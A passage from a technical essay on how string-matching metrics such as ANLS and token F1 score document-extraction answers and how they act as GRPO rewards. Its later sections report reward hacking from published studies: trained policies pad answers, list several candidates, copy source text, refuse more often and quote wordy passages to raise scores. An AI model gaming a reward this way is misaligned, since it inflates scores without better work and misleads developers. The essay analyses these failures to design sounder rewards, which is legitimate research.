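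CUAD's rule makes the difference larger. A passage can omit half of a clause's distinct words and still match, or it can include the whole clause and add as many new distinct words as the clause contains, so there is twice as much room for adding as for omitting. The safest answer can also be one that no annotator would choose. Suppose one annotator would mark a 10-word clause and another the 40-word sentence around it, with no repeated words. A copy of either has a J of 0.25 with the other, so it matches only if the annotator marked that same passage. A 20-word passage that contains the clause and lies inside the sentence has a J of 0.5 with both, so it gets full credit in either case.

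ANLS gives less room for such compromises. "Net 30 days" is a third as long as "net 30 days from receipt of goods", so each scores 0 if the other is the gold value. If the annotator could have chosen either, a model has to output the more likely one. A careful reader of the invoice can also get 0 for including a phrase that another careful reader would have included.

### Several accepted answers

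Datasets often handle this disagreement by accepting more than one answer. SQuAD's development and test sets have at least three answers per question, and Biten's dataset has up to two, such as "New York" and "To New York" for a train's destination. A short and a long version can then both score 1, which removes the reason to hedge between the listed versions.

Accepting more than one answer also raises the score of copies that are longer than any accepted answer. If the terms field accepts only "net 30 days", the whole line scores 0.5 under token F1 and 0 under ANLS. If it also accepts "net 30 days from receipt of goods", the line scores 0.88 (14/16) under token F1 and 0.70 (33/47) under ANLS. The longest accepted answer inside the copied passage determines how much extra text a copy can include and still score well, even if a payment program can use only the shortest.

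*MeeQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about meeting transcripts, uses a correction that reduces this effect. If a question has n accepted answers, the scoring program leaves out each one in turn, takes the highest score over the remaining n − 1, and averages the n results. The correction was meant to make comparisons between models and people fair, since a person's answer can only be scored against the n − 1 answers that others gave. It also makes a score depend less on a single long answer. If all three versions of the payment terms are acceptable, the whole line scores 0.50, 0.71 and 0.88 against them, so the usual method gives it 0.88. Leaving out the longest version reduces the maximum to 0.71, and the average over the three rounds is 0.82. The correction also lowers the score of a legitimate answer that only one annotator gave, so an exact copy of the longest version would drop from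 1 to 0.94.

*MeeQA* also compares the positions of words in the transcript instead of the words themselves, because its answers are long sentences. With ordinary token F1, a long passage from the wrong part of a contract gets some credit for words like "of", "shall" and "party", which occur in almost every clause. Matching positions removes that credit, but a copy that contains the gold value still scores 2g/(g + L).

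### Why containment scores are still in use

Containment does not penalize extra length, but it gives full credit to correct answers that other metrics mark down for wordiness. According to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025), generative models often give wordy but correct answers, so evaluations often use a containment version of exact match. For the gold value "42", the correct answer "The answer is 42" scores 0 under ANLS and 0.5 under token F1.

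Such answers are common enough to affect published scores. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, examined the answers that official scoring rejected for six models on six benchmarks. A language model judged whether each rejected answer meant the same as the gold value. In a check of 570 cases against human labels, 97.6% of the answers that the judge accepted were acceptable. On DocVQA, it accepted between 19% and 46% of the rejected answers, depending on the model, and counting these as correct raised the scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points. Some of the accepted answers had extra words, but others differed from the gold value in spelling or spacing, so they don't all support a containment rule.

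As a second check, Ye and colleagues used a containment rule that required the gold value to appear as complete words and have more than three characters. The complete-word requirement prevents "11,284.50" from counting as a correct total when the gold value is "1,284.50", and "unpaid" from matching "paid". The length requirement excludes short values such as a quantity of "12", which could match almost any page with enough numbers on it. The rule still accepts "not approved" when the gold value is "approved", and a list of every total on the page when the gold value is one of them.

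Ye and colleagues describe the result as a conservative lower bound on the number of acceptable answers that the official score rejects. This is plausible for their data because they asked the models for a single word or phrase. In "The sign says STOP", for example, the extra words contain no rival answer. But containment scoring rewards longer responses, and it is reliable only when models keep them short. If a model returned whole paragraphs or lists, the containment rule would accept responses in which the model never chose between the candidates, and the count would no longer be a lower bound.

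Removing the wrapper before scoring is safer than ignoring it. The scoring program in *Keep Images in Sight* extracts the text that follows phrases introducing a final answer, then applies ANLS with its usual cut-off. "The answer is 42" becomes "42" and scores 1, while a copied paragraph is left unchanged and scores 0 if it is at least twice as long as the gold value. The program recognizes only the phrases its developers anticipated, so some correct answers will still lose credit.

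*OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 10,000 questions about text in images, combines the two methods. For ordinary questions, it checks for containment if the gold value has fewer than five words and uses ANLS otherwise. This makes sense because a few words of introduction can reduce a short answer's ANLS to 0. But most invoice fields have fewer than five words. Under this rule, the whole line from the Harbor Paper invoice would score 1 for "net 30 days", and so would the whole page. If the gold value were "net 30 days from receipt", ANLS would apply, and any answer of 48 characters or more that contains it would score 0.

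## How are these scores used as training rewards?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method introduced earlier, compares the scores of several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, even if none of them is correct. A score of 0.875 can therefore make an answer more likely if the others in its group scored lower, and less likely if they scored higher.

### One update, step by step

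Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, describe the standard procedure for one question:

1. The policy samples several answers, and a reward function scores each one.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
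3. The update makes every token (a short piece of text that the model outputs in one step) more likely if its answer has a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative.

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO uses the group's mean score as the baseline, so it needs no second model to predict how well an answer should score. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. In Wang's experiments, the limits are a rise of 28% and a fall of 20%. A penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen reference model.

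Suppose the reward is ANLS, the total on the Harbor Paper invoice is "1,284.50", and the policy samples these four answers:

| Answer | ANLS | Advantage | Exact match | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,284.50 | 0.875 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,234.50 | 0.875 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 650.00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 550.00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean ANLS is 0.4375 and every reward differs from it by 0.4375, so the standard deviation is also 0.4375 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers, get ±0.87.) Under exact match, all four rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal.

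ANLS therefore makes two wrong totals more likely. This can still help the policy learn, because both have seven of the eight characters right, while "650.00" and "550.00" are amounts from the line items. The update moves the policy toward the right part of the page, which exact match can't do here.

But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces the wrong digits. If the errors vary, as they do here, each correct digit appears in more answers than any one wrong digit, and repeated updates could lead to the correct total. If the policy always misreads the 1 as a 7, every answer in the group contains the 7, so comparing their scores doesn't penalize it.

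Groups with no signal are common when a task is hard. Wang and colleagues measured how often at least one answer earned an all-or-nothing reward. With four answers per question, this happened in 19% of training steps for mathematics and 27% for code. With sixteen, the figures were 43% and 44%. A model that reads most invoices well would rarely have this problem, but might on a poor scan. If the model reads a faint total correctly 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer.

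### What happens when one answer is correct?

If "1,284.50" replaces "550.00" in the group above, the correct answer gets an advantage of +0.78, the two near misses get +0.47 each, and "650.00" gets −1.72. If the group instead contains the correct total and three near misses at 0.875, the correct total gets +1.73 and each near miss gets −0.58. Exact match would give this second group the same advantages.

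A near miss that scores 0.875 is above the group mean whenever the group has more than one unrelated answer for every seven correct ones. In a group of eight, one unrelated answer is enough. With six correct answers, one near miss and one unrelated answer, the near miss gets an advantage of +0.05, while each correct answer gets +0.43.

Partial credit therefore helps near misses most while the policy often chooses the wrong text, and it stops helping them once nearly all answers are close and some are exact. Developers would want this behavior, but it requires the policy to sample the correct answer at least occasionally.

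If none of the sampled answers is correct, near misses are compared only with each other. Suppose the correct total is "1,284.50", three answers are "7,284.50" and one is "11,284.50". The larger total scores 0.89, and the others score 0.875. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference of 0.014 into an advantage of +1.73 for the larger total, as much as a correct answer would get among three equally scored near misses. The update therefore favors the answer that is 10,000 too high over the one that is 6,000 too high.

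Giving near misses less credit does not solve this. If they scored 0.1 instead of 0.875 in the original group, their advantage would still be +1, because the division cancels the change in scale. The size of the credit matters only when the group also contains a correct answer. In such a group, a near miss scoring 0.1 would be above the mean only if unrelated answers outnumbered correct ones by more than nine to one.

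Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *NEXT* uses a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, so "11,284.50" would get an advantage of about +0.01, and less partial credit would lead to a smaller update.

### Which systems train on these scores?

*Doc-V*, mentioned earlier, is one of several systems that use ANLS as a reward. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that transcribes pages, answers questions about them and extracts fields. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (Zuming Huang, Jun Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents two models, the smaller Flash and the larger Pro, mainly for transcribing full pages. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, to test a change to GRPO.

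| System | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Field extraction | Edit similarity of field values, 0 for missing fields |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Document questions | ANLS |
| Infinity-Parser2 | Full page as text | Edit similarity |
| Infinity-Parser2 | Full page with element positions | 0.7 × edit similarity + 0.3 × overlap between predicted and correct areas |
| Infinity-Parser2 | Document questions | ANLS |
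| Wang and colleagues | Document questions | ANLS, plus 1 for the required format |

Of the three, only Xiaomi-OCR-0 has a reward for extracted fields. Its scoring program checks that the output is valid JSON, then matches the fields and compares their values. An output scores 0 if the program can't parse it or if it exceeds a length limit. The SeerRay Team mentions no cut-off for field values. Without one, "650.00" would score 0.25 against "1,284.50" instead of 0. In the group of four above, the near misses would still be at +1 and the other two at −1.

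Scoring a whole record at once can reinforce an incorrect value in one field. Suppose the reward is the average score over an invoice's five fields. Two of the sampled records have the wrong total, "7,284.50", but are otherwise correct, so they score 0.975. Two others have the correct total but shorten the vendor to "Harbor Paper", so they score 0.926. The records with the wrong total get an advantage of +1, and those with the correct total get −1. Since the advantage applies to the whole record, the update makes the correct total less likely because of a mistake in the vendor's name.

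A single value affects the reward even less when the reward covers a full page, as in Infinity-Parser2. On a page of 3,000 characters, one wrong digit lowers edit similarity by about 0.0003. Other small differences between transcriptions, such as a misread sentence or a missing heading, will usually determine which one the update reinforces.

Xiaomi-OCR-0 discards any group in which all answers earn the same reward. It also trains on difficult examples and gives more weight to those where the model's repeated readings disagree, which makes groups with different rewards more likely. But if every answer in a group is the same misreading, "7,284.50", the group is discarded and does nothing to correct the error.

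### How much did reinforcement learning add?

The table shows results before and after the reinforcement stage. Both tests use ANLS, which was also the reward for questions in training all these models.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | DocVQA | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | InfographicVQA | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash | InfographicVQA | 74.94 | 75.94 |
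| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | InfographicVQA | 86.12 | 86.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16 answers per question | DocVQA | 91.33 | 94.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16 answers per question | InfographicVQA | 73.10 | 76.65 |

The gains for Qwen2.5-VL-3B look largest partly because it had no earlier training on these questions. Wang and colleagues also trained it to imitate the gold answers to the same 9,000 questions, without any reward, and this alone raised its DocVQA score to 92.94. GRPO with four answers per question reached 93.15 but did worse than imitation on InfographicVQA and on Biten's photographs. It beat imitation on all three tests only with eight or more answers per question.

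In ordinary GRPO, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives one answer, so a slip in the answer can make good reasoning look bad. Wang's method instead samples four answers from each of four pieces of reasoning and averages their rewards. It achieves about the same result as ordinary GRPO with sixteen answers, in roughly two-thirds of the time per step. According to the team's approximate analysis, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to the number of answers per piece of reasoning. Sampling more reasoning with only one answer each leaves some of that variance in place.

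Averaging the reward over several sampled answers reduces random error but doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. If a line of reasoning always leads to "7,284.50", its average reward is 0.875 no matter how many answers the policy samples from it.

For Xiaomi-OCR-0, the average over five question-answering tests rose from 78.1 to 83.2. About two-thirds of that gain came from TextVQA, where the score rose from 62.0 to 78.6. The model it started from had already scored 68.3 on TextVQA, so some of the gain only recovered what an earlier training stage had lost. The SeerRay Team also trained a version by distillation, in which the small model learns from larger, specialized ones. That version also scored 93.1 on DocVQA, so reaching that score does not require training the small model directly on ANLS.

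*NEXT* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta built to recommend videos and that scores within a point of people on DocVQA. The last GRPO stage raised its ANLS from 96.96 to 97.28. But the paper describes the reward for that stage only as "task-specific preference signals", so the gain is not clear evidence about training on ANLS. The stage was meant to produce concise answers and stable formatting, among other things, and both can raise ANLS without the model reading any better.

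*NEXT* does use edit similarity in an earlier stage, where the model learns by imitation. If a question has several acceptable answers, the program picks the one closest to the model's current prediction as the training target. This is a safer use of similarity because the program chooses only among acceptable answers, never near misses.

### What can't a higher ANLS show?

Xiaomi-OCR-0 gained 0.9 points on DocVQA, which is equal to nine full marks per 1,000 questions. Three very different changes could each produce that gain:

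| Change in the answers | Questions changed per 1,000 | Gain in exact match |
|---|---|---|
| From unrelated to correct | 9 | 0.9 points |
| From a near miss at 0.875 to correct | 72 | 7.2 points |
| From unrelated to a near miss at 0.875 | about 10 | 0 |

Testing on new documents shows that the model didn't simply memorize the training answers. It doesn't distinguish between these changes, because the test gives near misses the same credit as the reward did. Comparing exact-match accuracy before and after training would distinguish them, but no system in the table of gains has a reported exact-match score for DocVQA.

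The SeerRay Team tests field extraction by exact match on 1,655 document photos and app screenshots. Xiaomi-OCR-0 got 59.1% right, compared with 35.0% for the model it started from. Accuracy rose from 1% to 84% on ID cards, but only from 63% to 65% on invoices. These gains reflect the entire training recipe, including about 170 million examples, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

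Infinity-Parser2 provides better evidence that training on edit similarity can also improve other measures. In one experiment, Huang's team used edit similarity as the only reward for the Flash model. The model's score on olmOCR-Bench, which checks specific pieces of content on a page, rose from 81.4 to 83.4. The reported margins of error on this benchmark are around one point, so the gain is probably real.

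In the same experiment, the edit distance on English pages got slightly worse, rising from 0.118 to 0.129, although the reward measured something close to it. Adding the reward for element positions lowered it to 0.122, still worse than before reinforcement learning. In the full training run, Pro's score for converting charts to tables fell from 88.43 to 86.50, even though the same metric was used as the reward for that task. This may be because one model was learning eight kinds of task at once.

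### Do fixed formulas limit reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when training reinforces an exploit. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* claims that using deterministic metrics "structurally limits reward hacking", unlike using a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to judge answers. None of its ablations compares the two kinds of reward, so the claim rests on reasoning about how they work.

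Part of that reasoning is sound. A learned reward model can overrate some outputs in ways its developers did not expect, and training can find those outputs. A fixed formula always gives the same score to the same pair of strings, so developers can work out in advance which wrong answers will score well. Under edit similarity, only the gold value scores 1, so a policy that is certain of the text gets the highest reward by writing it exactly.

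An uncertain policy can sometimes earn a higher average reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Suppose a blurred scan leaves three equally likely readings of a total: "1,284.50", "1,239.50" and "7,234.50". Each differs from the other two by two characters, so choosing one of them earns an average ANLS of 0.83. The answer "1,234.50" is always wrong, but it differs from each reading by only one character, so it always earns 0.875. A policy trained long enough on such pages could learn to give answers like this. This follows from the formula and does not mean that any of these models learned to do it.

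The report also claims that, because its rewards are verifiable, the advantage "reflects genuine task quality rather than a learned proxy". But edit similarity is also a proxy, though not a learned one. Huang and Huang's team recognized this when designing the reward for element positions. They rejected edit distance because moving a box by a few pixels can change the digits of its coordinates, and therefore its score, out of proportion to the error. An invoice total has the same problem, but the page reward still scores it as text.

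A fixed formula also gives misleading rewards when the gold values are wrong. Other models produced the labels for some of Infinity-Parser2's training data, and the report acknowledges that errors remain after filtering. If the gold value for a total is "7,284.50" but the document says "1,284.50", an output with the correct value scores 0.875 and one that repeats the error scores 1, so GRPO makes the error more likely.

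## Have trained models been seen to exploit such scores?

The published results do not settle whether trained models exploit these scores in document extraction. An exploit would raise ANLS or token F1 while the share of exactly correct values stayed flat. None of the models trained on ANLS above has a reported exact-match score for DocVQA, so their gains cannot be checked this way.

The cases below come from related tasks: finding answers with a search tool, naming the emotions in a video, writing long answers from source passages, and quoting from long documents. None of the rewards compares spelling, so the cases are evidence about padding, listing and copying, but not about near misses such as "7,284.50" for "1,284.50".

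### Rewards that ignore extra words

Filling in blanks is the task most like field extraction. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) hid one to four short spans, such as names, dates, technical terms and numbers, in Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models to recover them with a search tool. Half of the reward was for following the output format and half for the answer. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they compared three ways of scoring the answer.

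One was token recall, the share of the gold value's words that appear in the answer. The policy learned to add a lot of irrelevant information, and its answers became much longer. This is expected from the formula, because an extra word can never lower recall and may match a gold word by chance.

Wu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × gold length))

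The penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the gold value, and it can't exceed 0.8. The table shows the score for an answer that contains the whole gold value, with token F1 for comparison.

| Length of answer relative to gold value | Recall | Recall with penalty | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 16 times | 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 32 times | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
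| 64 times | 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 128 times | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The penalty made answers much shorter, but the policy listed several candidates within the length still allowed. The table shows why. Ignoring separators, a list of eight one-word dates incurs no penalty. If sixteen dates are equally likely, naming one scores 0.06 on average, listing eight scores 0.50, and listing all sixteen scores 0.80. On the Harbor Paper invoice, where the correct answer is "net 30 days", returning the whole line would get full marks, and returning a 300-word page would still score 0.27. A short wrong answer such as "due on receipt" would score 0.

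In the third version, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the answer agreed with the gold value. The policy trained with this reward scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained with plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one trained with recall and the penalty. The same model also judged the evaluation, which favors the policy trained on its judgments, so part of the gap may be adaptation to that judge. The growth in length does not depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues report observing the candidate lists but give no count.

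They chose the judge for training but still report their main results by token recall. Training with the judge gave the final models little incentive to pad their answers, but the recall scores don't show how much each system wrote. In their table, Search-R1, an earlier method for training models to search, has a recall of 70.59 on the question set HotpotQA. Sun and colleagues, whose ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a model that imitates one, report exact-match scores of 31.2% and 32.8% for two versions of Search-R1 on the same set. Both teams used Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, but they trained and tested Search-R1 separately, so the different metrics explain an unknown part of the gap.

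Sun and colleagues also found that the policy often produced very long answers in preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match. They explain this as a way to increase the chance of including the correct answer.

That explanation fits a containment test but not exact match in the usual sense, where the cleaned answer has to equal the gold value. Under that rule, adding words to a correct answer reduces its reward to 0, and adding words to a wrong answer gains nothing. Sun and colleagues define exact match as equality after normalization for their evaluation, but they do not say whether the early reward followed the same rule, and they give no lengths or scores for those early runs. If the early reward did require equality, something else made the answers longer.

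### Rewards that count extra words

Sun and colleagues switched to token F1 as the reward and then tested the trained policies by strict exact match. The results favored F1. Document extraction lacks a similar comparison. The table shows the exact-match scores of one model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Base, before and after training.

| Question set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| TriviaQA | 19.4% | 61.6% |
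| PopQA | 11.2% | 41.4% |
| HotpotQA | 4.4% | 33.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 6.8% | 34.6% |
| MuSiQue | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Bamboogle | 5.6% | 13.9% |

The average rose from 8.8% to 34.5%. Some of this gain probably comes from better formatting, because base models often fail to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of the same model is a fairer starting point. It averaged 25.1% when it simply received retrieved documents and 31.7% after training on F1.

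So a policy trained on token F1 can also improve on exact match, a stricter test. This result does not rule out some exploitation during training. About two-thirds of the answers still failed to match, and Sun and colleagues do not report how many of those contained extra words or several candidates. They also do not report F1 scores for the trained policies, which would show whether F1 rose faster than exact match. Their prompt also discouraged long answers by asking for the answer "without detailed illustrations" and giving the one-word example "Beijing".

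Counting extra words does not help if the score treats many of them as the same word. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, with no fixed list of labels. The gold value is a set of emotion words, and spelling would be a poor basis for comparing them. An earlier paper on the same approach, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "sadness" and "madness", which look alike (their edit similarity is 0.86) but mean different things.

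The reward instead replaces each word with a group. It reduces "happier" to "happy" and merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful". It then merges specific emotions into broader ones with an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges emotions around a few core ones. The reward is the F1 score between the predicted and gold groups, averaged over five wheels.

The trained model tended to give long answers full of emotion words. Suppose the gold value is "happy". "Happy, joyful, cheerful" still scores 1 if all three words belong to the same group, while "happy, angry" has a precision of one half and scores 0.67. Adding synonyms therefore doesn't lower the score, but adding words from a wrong group does. Lian and colleagues attribute the long lists to the greater chance of matching a gold word. The use of five wheels may add to this, because two words can share a group on one wheel but not on another.

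To shorten the lists, they multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the number of predicted words, n, exceeded the number of gold words, m. They tested three formulas:

| Gold words (m) | Predicted words (n) | 1/(n − m + 1) | m/n | log m / log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

All three stopped the overlong answers. Lian and colleagues describe the logarithmic formula as the most lenient, which is true for three or more gold words. With one gold word, it is the harshest, because log 1 is 0 and any longer answer loses its entire reward. Most invoice fields have a single correct value, so a developer who applied this formula to the number of values instead of words would give no credit for those fields to any list of two or more values.

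The long lists added little to the score. On a test set of 532 clips, the model scored 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. A model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84. The penalty therefore removed at most 0.8 points of the 5.6-point gain, and differences between training runs could account for some of that. The model had probably improved at naming emotions and, separately, kept adding words because nothing penalized them. Neither paper reports how many words the lists contained.

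Extra words could still lower scores on other tests. On four sentiment tests that only distinguish positive from negative, the model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than its predecessor. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming detailed emotions where one simple label would have been enough.

### Copying more and writing less

A policy can also exploit a reward by leaving things out. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question in several sentences, based on passages from a search. The reward is the share of sentences that a separate checking model finds supported by those passages, without any comparison to a gold value.

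They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The table also shows GRPO with two penalties meant to limit the damage. The last row shows DPO, another training method, which learns to prefer the better-supported answer in each pair. Copied words are those inside a verbatim match of at least five words. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

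| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
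| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

Exact match here must measure whether the correct short answers appear somewhere in the text, since no 74-word answer would equal a short gold value. With plain GRPO, the reward rose by 11.8 points while exact match fell by 17.9. This is the clearest case here of a reward rising while a separate check of the answers fell.

Copying pays because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and the passages support copied sentences at a rate of s_c and the model's own sentences at a rate of s_a, then:

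reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In an existing human-labelled dataset, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, a model could raise its average score from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying every sentence instead of none, without getting better at writing accurate sentences of its own.

The answers also became shorter. Pham's reward penalizes unsupported sentences but ignores missing information, so one supported sentence scores as well as five. The opposite happened in *MASKSEARCH*, where answers grew longer because recall penalizes missing words but ignores extra ones.

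GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues examined the sentences in samples from the untrained models that an update would have made more or less likely. The update would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models wrote themselves, and 58.8% of the empty ones. It would therefore have reinforced copying almost as often as the behavior the reward was meant to encourage.

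### Why the penalties did not solve it

Pham's two penalties each reduced copying, but the model raised its reward in other ways. Penalizing distance from the starting model kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On two Llama models, copying still rose under this penalty, from 38.0% to 41.3% on one and from 40.3% to 49.4% on the other, averaged over five test sets. The copying penalty reduced the share of copied words to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

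DPO also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues repeated the training with preference pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the share of copied words still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. Removing obvious examples of the exploit from the training data was not enough to stop it.

Their own method gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied and the passages support it but the question alone does not. The training update compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence can't gain credit from the rest of its answer. On Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over the five test sets, this reduced copied words from 28.1% to 22.2% and refusals from 4.9% to 0.2%, while answers grew from 97 to 109 words. Exact match on ASQA stayed about the same, at 44.9.

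Part of the improvement also appeared when people judged the answers. In a blind check of answers to 250 questions, they found 24.8% of the sentences from a Llama model trained this way unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. However, the method counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence, and the trained model refuses less often even when the passages do not contain the answer.

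Document extraction can't adopt the ban on copying, because the task is to copy the right value. The result is still relevant to a common safeguard, which checks whether an extracted value appears on the page. If this check were used as the reward, a policy would get full marks for copying any amount from the Harbor Paper invoice, even from the wrong field. For example, it could return "650.00", the price of the A4 paper, as the total.

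### Rewarding the passages a model quotes

Some systems reward the evidence a model quotes as well as its final answer. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents while quoting passages in their reasoning. A correct answer earned 2 points, a valid format earned 1, and the quotations earned an average score of up to 1.

A separate, unchanging model scores each quotation by how hard its words are to predict. It measures the average surprise per token twice, once with the document and the question in view and once without either. In one variant, which Yu and colleagues tested for comparison, the reward is the difference between the two:

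raw gain = surprise without the document − surprise with it

They report that the policy exploited this by quoting needlessly wordy or obscure passages. Obscure text is hard to predict without the document, so the document can remove more surprise. The reward they propose divides this difference by the surprise without the document:

relative gain = 1 − surprise with the document / surprise without it

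They tested both versions on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. A long quotation can't directly earn credit on this test, so the scores are a useful check on the reward.

| Reward for quotations | 8-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Raw gain | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| Relative gain | 36.2 | 35.4 |

Raw gain slightly lowered the larger model's score but raised the smaller model's. The exploit therefore seems to have prevented much of the possible benefit without consistently lowering scores. Relative gain helped both models, so rewarding quotations can improve answers.

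The relative version removes the advantage of obscure text but still leaves some reason to copy. Any verbatim quotation is easy to predict once the document is in view, whether or not it helps to answer the question. Longer quotations could also score slightly higher, because most of the remaining surprise is about where the quotation starts, and averaging over more tokens reduces its effect. Suppose the start adds 10 units of surprise in total, the rest adds none, and each token would have 3 units without the document. A quotation of 10 tokens then scores 0.67, and one of 100 tokens scores 0.97. This is a prediction from the formula, and the gains on LongBench v2 suggest that any such effect did not outweigh the benefits.

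### A direct test for document extraction

The missing experiment would train copies of one model on the same documents, each with a different reward, such as containment, token F1, ANLS or exact match. A strict checker would score every output during training without affecting the reward. The *MASKSEARCH* comparison does part of this by tracking length, recall and a judge's score during training. Pham's also measures copying and refusals. A version for document extraction could use a stricter check than either, because an invoice total has one correct value, which a program can check without a judge.

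The formulas for copying and listing predict a different pattern for each reward:

| Reward | Expected change when the policy is unsure | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Longer answers, up to the maximum length | Length relative to the gold value |
| Token F1 | Two or three candidates, or extra words around a clause | Number of candidates per answer |
| ANLS | Short answers with wrong characters | Average ANLS of the inexact answers |
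| Exact match | No padding or listing | Share of exactly correct values |

Near misses may increase early in training and later be replaced by exact answers, so an early increase would not be enough to show an exploit. If near misses stay common while ANLS remains high, the policy has settled on wrong answers that score well. The exact-match run is needed for comparison because some values may be unreadable regardless of the reward.

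The documents would have to make exploits possible. Contracts with several dates, invoices with both a deposit and a balance, and poor scans would be better tests than clean invoices with one clearly labeled total. The output format should also allow longer answers, since a model can't list several dates in a field that accepts only one, even if the reward favored it.

The test set needs to be fairly large. With 5,000 independent fields and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, nearly half of Xiaomi-OCR-0's 0.9-point gain on DocVQA. The real uncertainty would be larger, because fields from the same document are not fully independent. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would show whether a difference comes from the reward or from chance.

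## What happens when fields are checked by type or by pass-or-fail tests?

A scoring program can compare amounts, dates and identifiers by value and keep string similarity for names and free text. A wrong total then gets no partial credit for resembling the correct one, and a correct date in another format gets full credit. *FinixDoc* (2026), a paper on a model for reading financial documents, reports that the riskiest errors are concentrated in elements such as amounts, dates and ID numbers, and that generic text similarity does not capture these errors well.

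The table shows new scores for answers for the Harbor Paper invoice. This time the program reads the total as a number, the date as a calendar date and the payment terms as a number of days. It ignores spaces in the invoice number and uses ANLS for the vendor.

| Gold value | Answer | ANLS | By type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,284.50 | 1284.50 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1,284.50 | 7,284.50 | 0.875 | 0 |
| INV-20417 | INV- 20417 | 0.90 | 1 |
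| INV-20417 | INV-20471 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2026-03-12 | 12 March 2026 | 0 | 1 |
| 2026-03-12 | 2026-12-03 | 0.60 | 0 |
| net 30 days | 30 days net | 0 | 1 |
| net 30 days | net 60 days | 0.91 | 0 |
| Harbor Paper Supply | Harb0r Paper Supply | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose one record contains the five answers that differ from the gold values only in format or by a misread letter. It averages 0.54 under ANLS and 0.99 when each field is checked by type. A second record, with the right vendor and the four wrong values, averages 0.83 under ANLS and 0.20 by type. ANLS therefore scores the record with four wrong values higher than the one a bookkeeper could use.

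### How do existing systems divide the fields?

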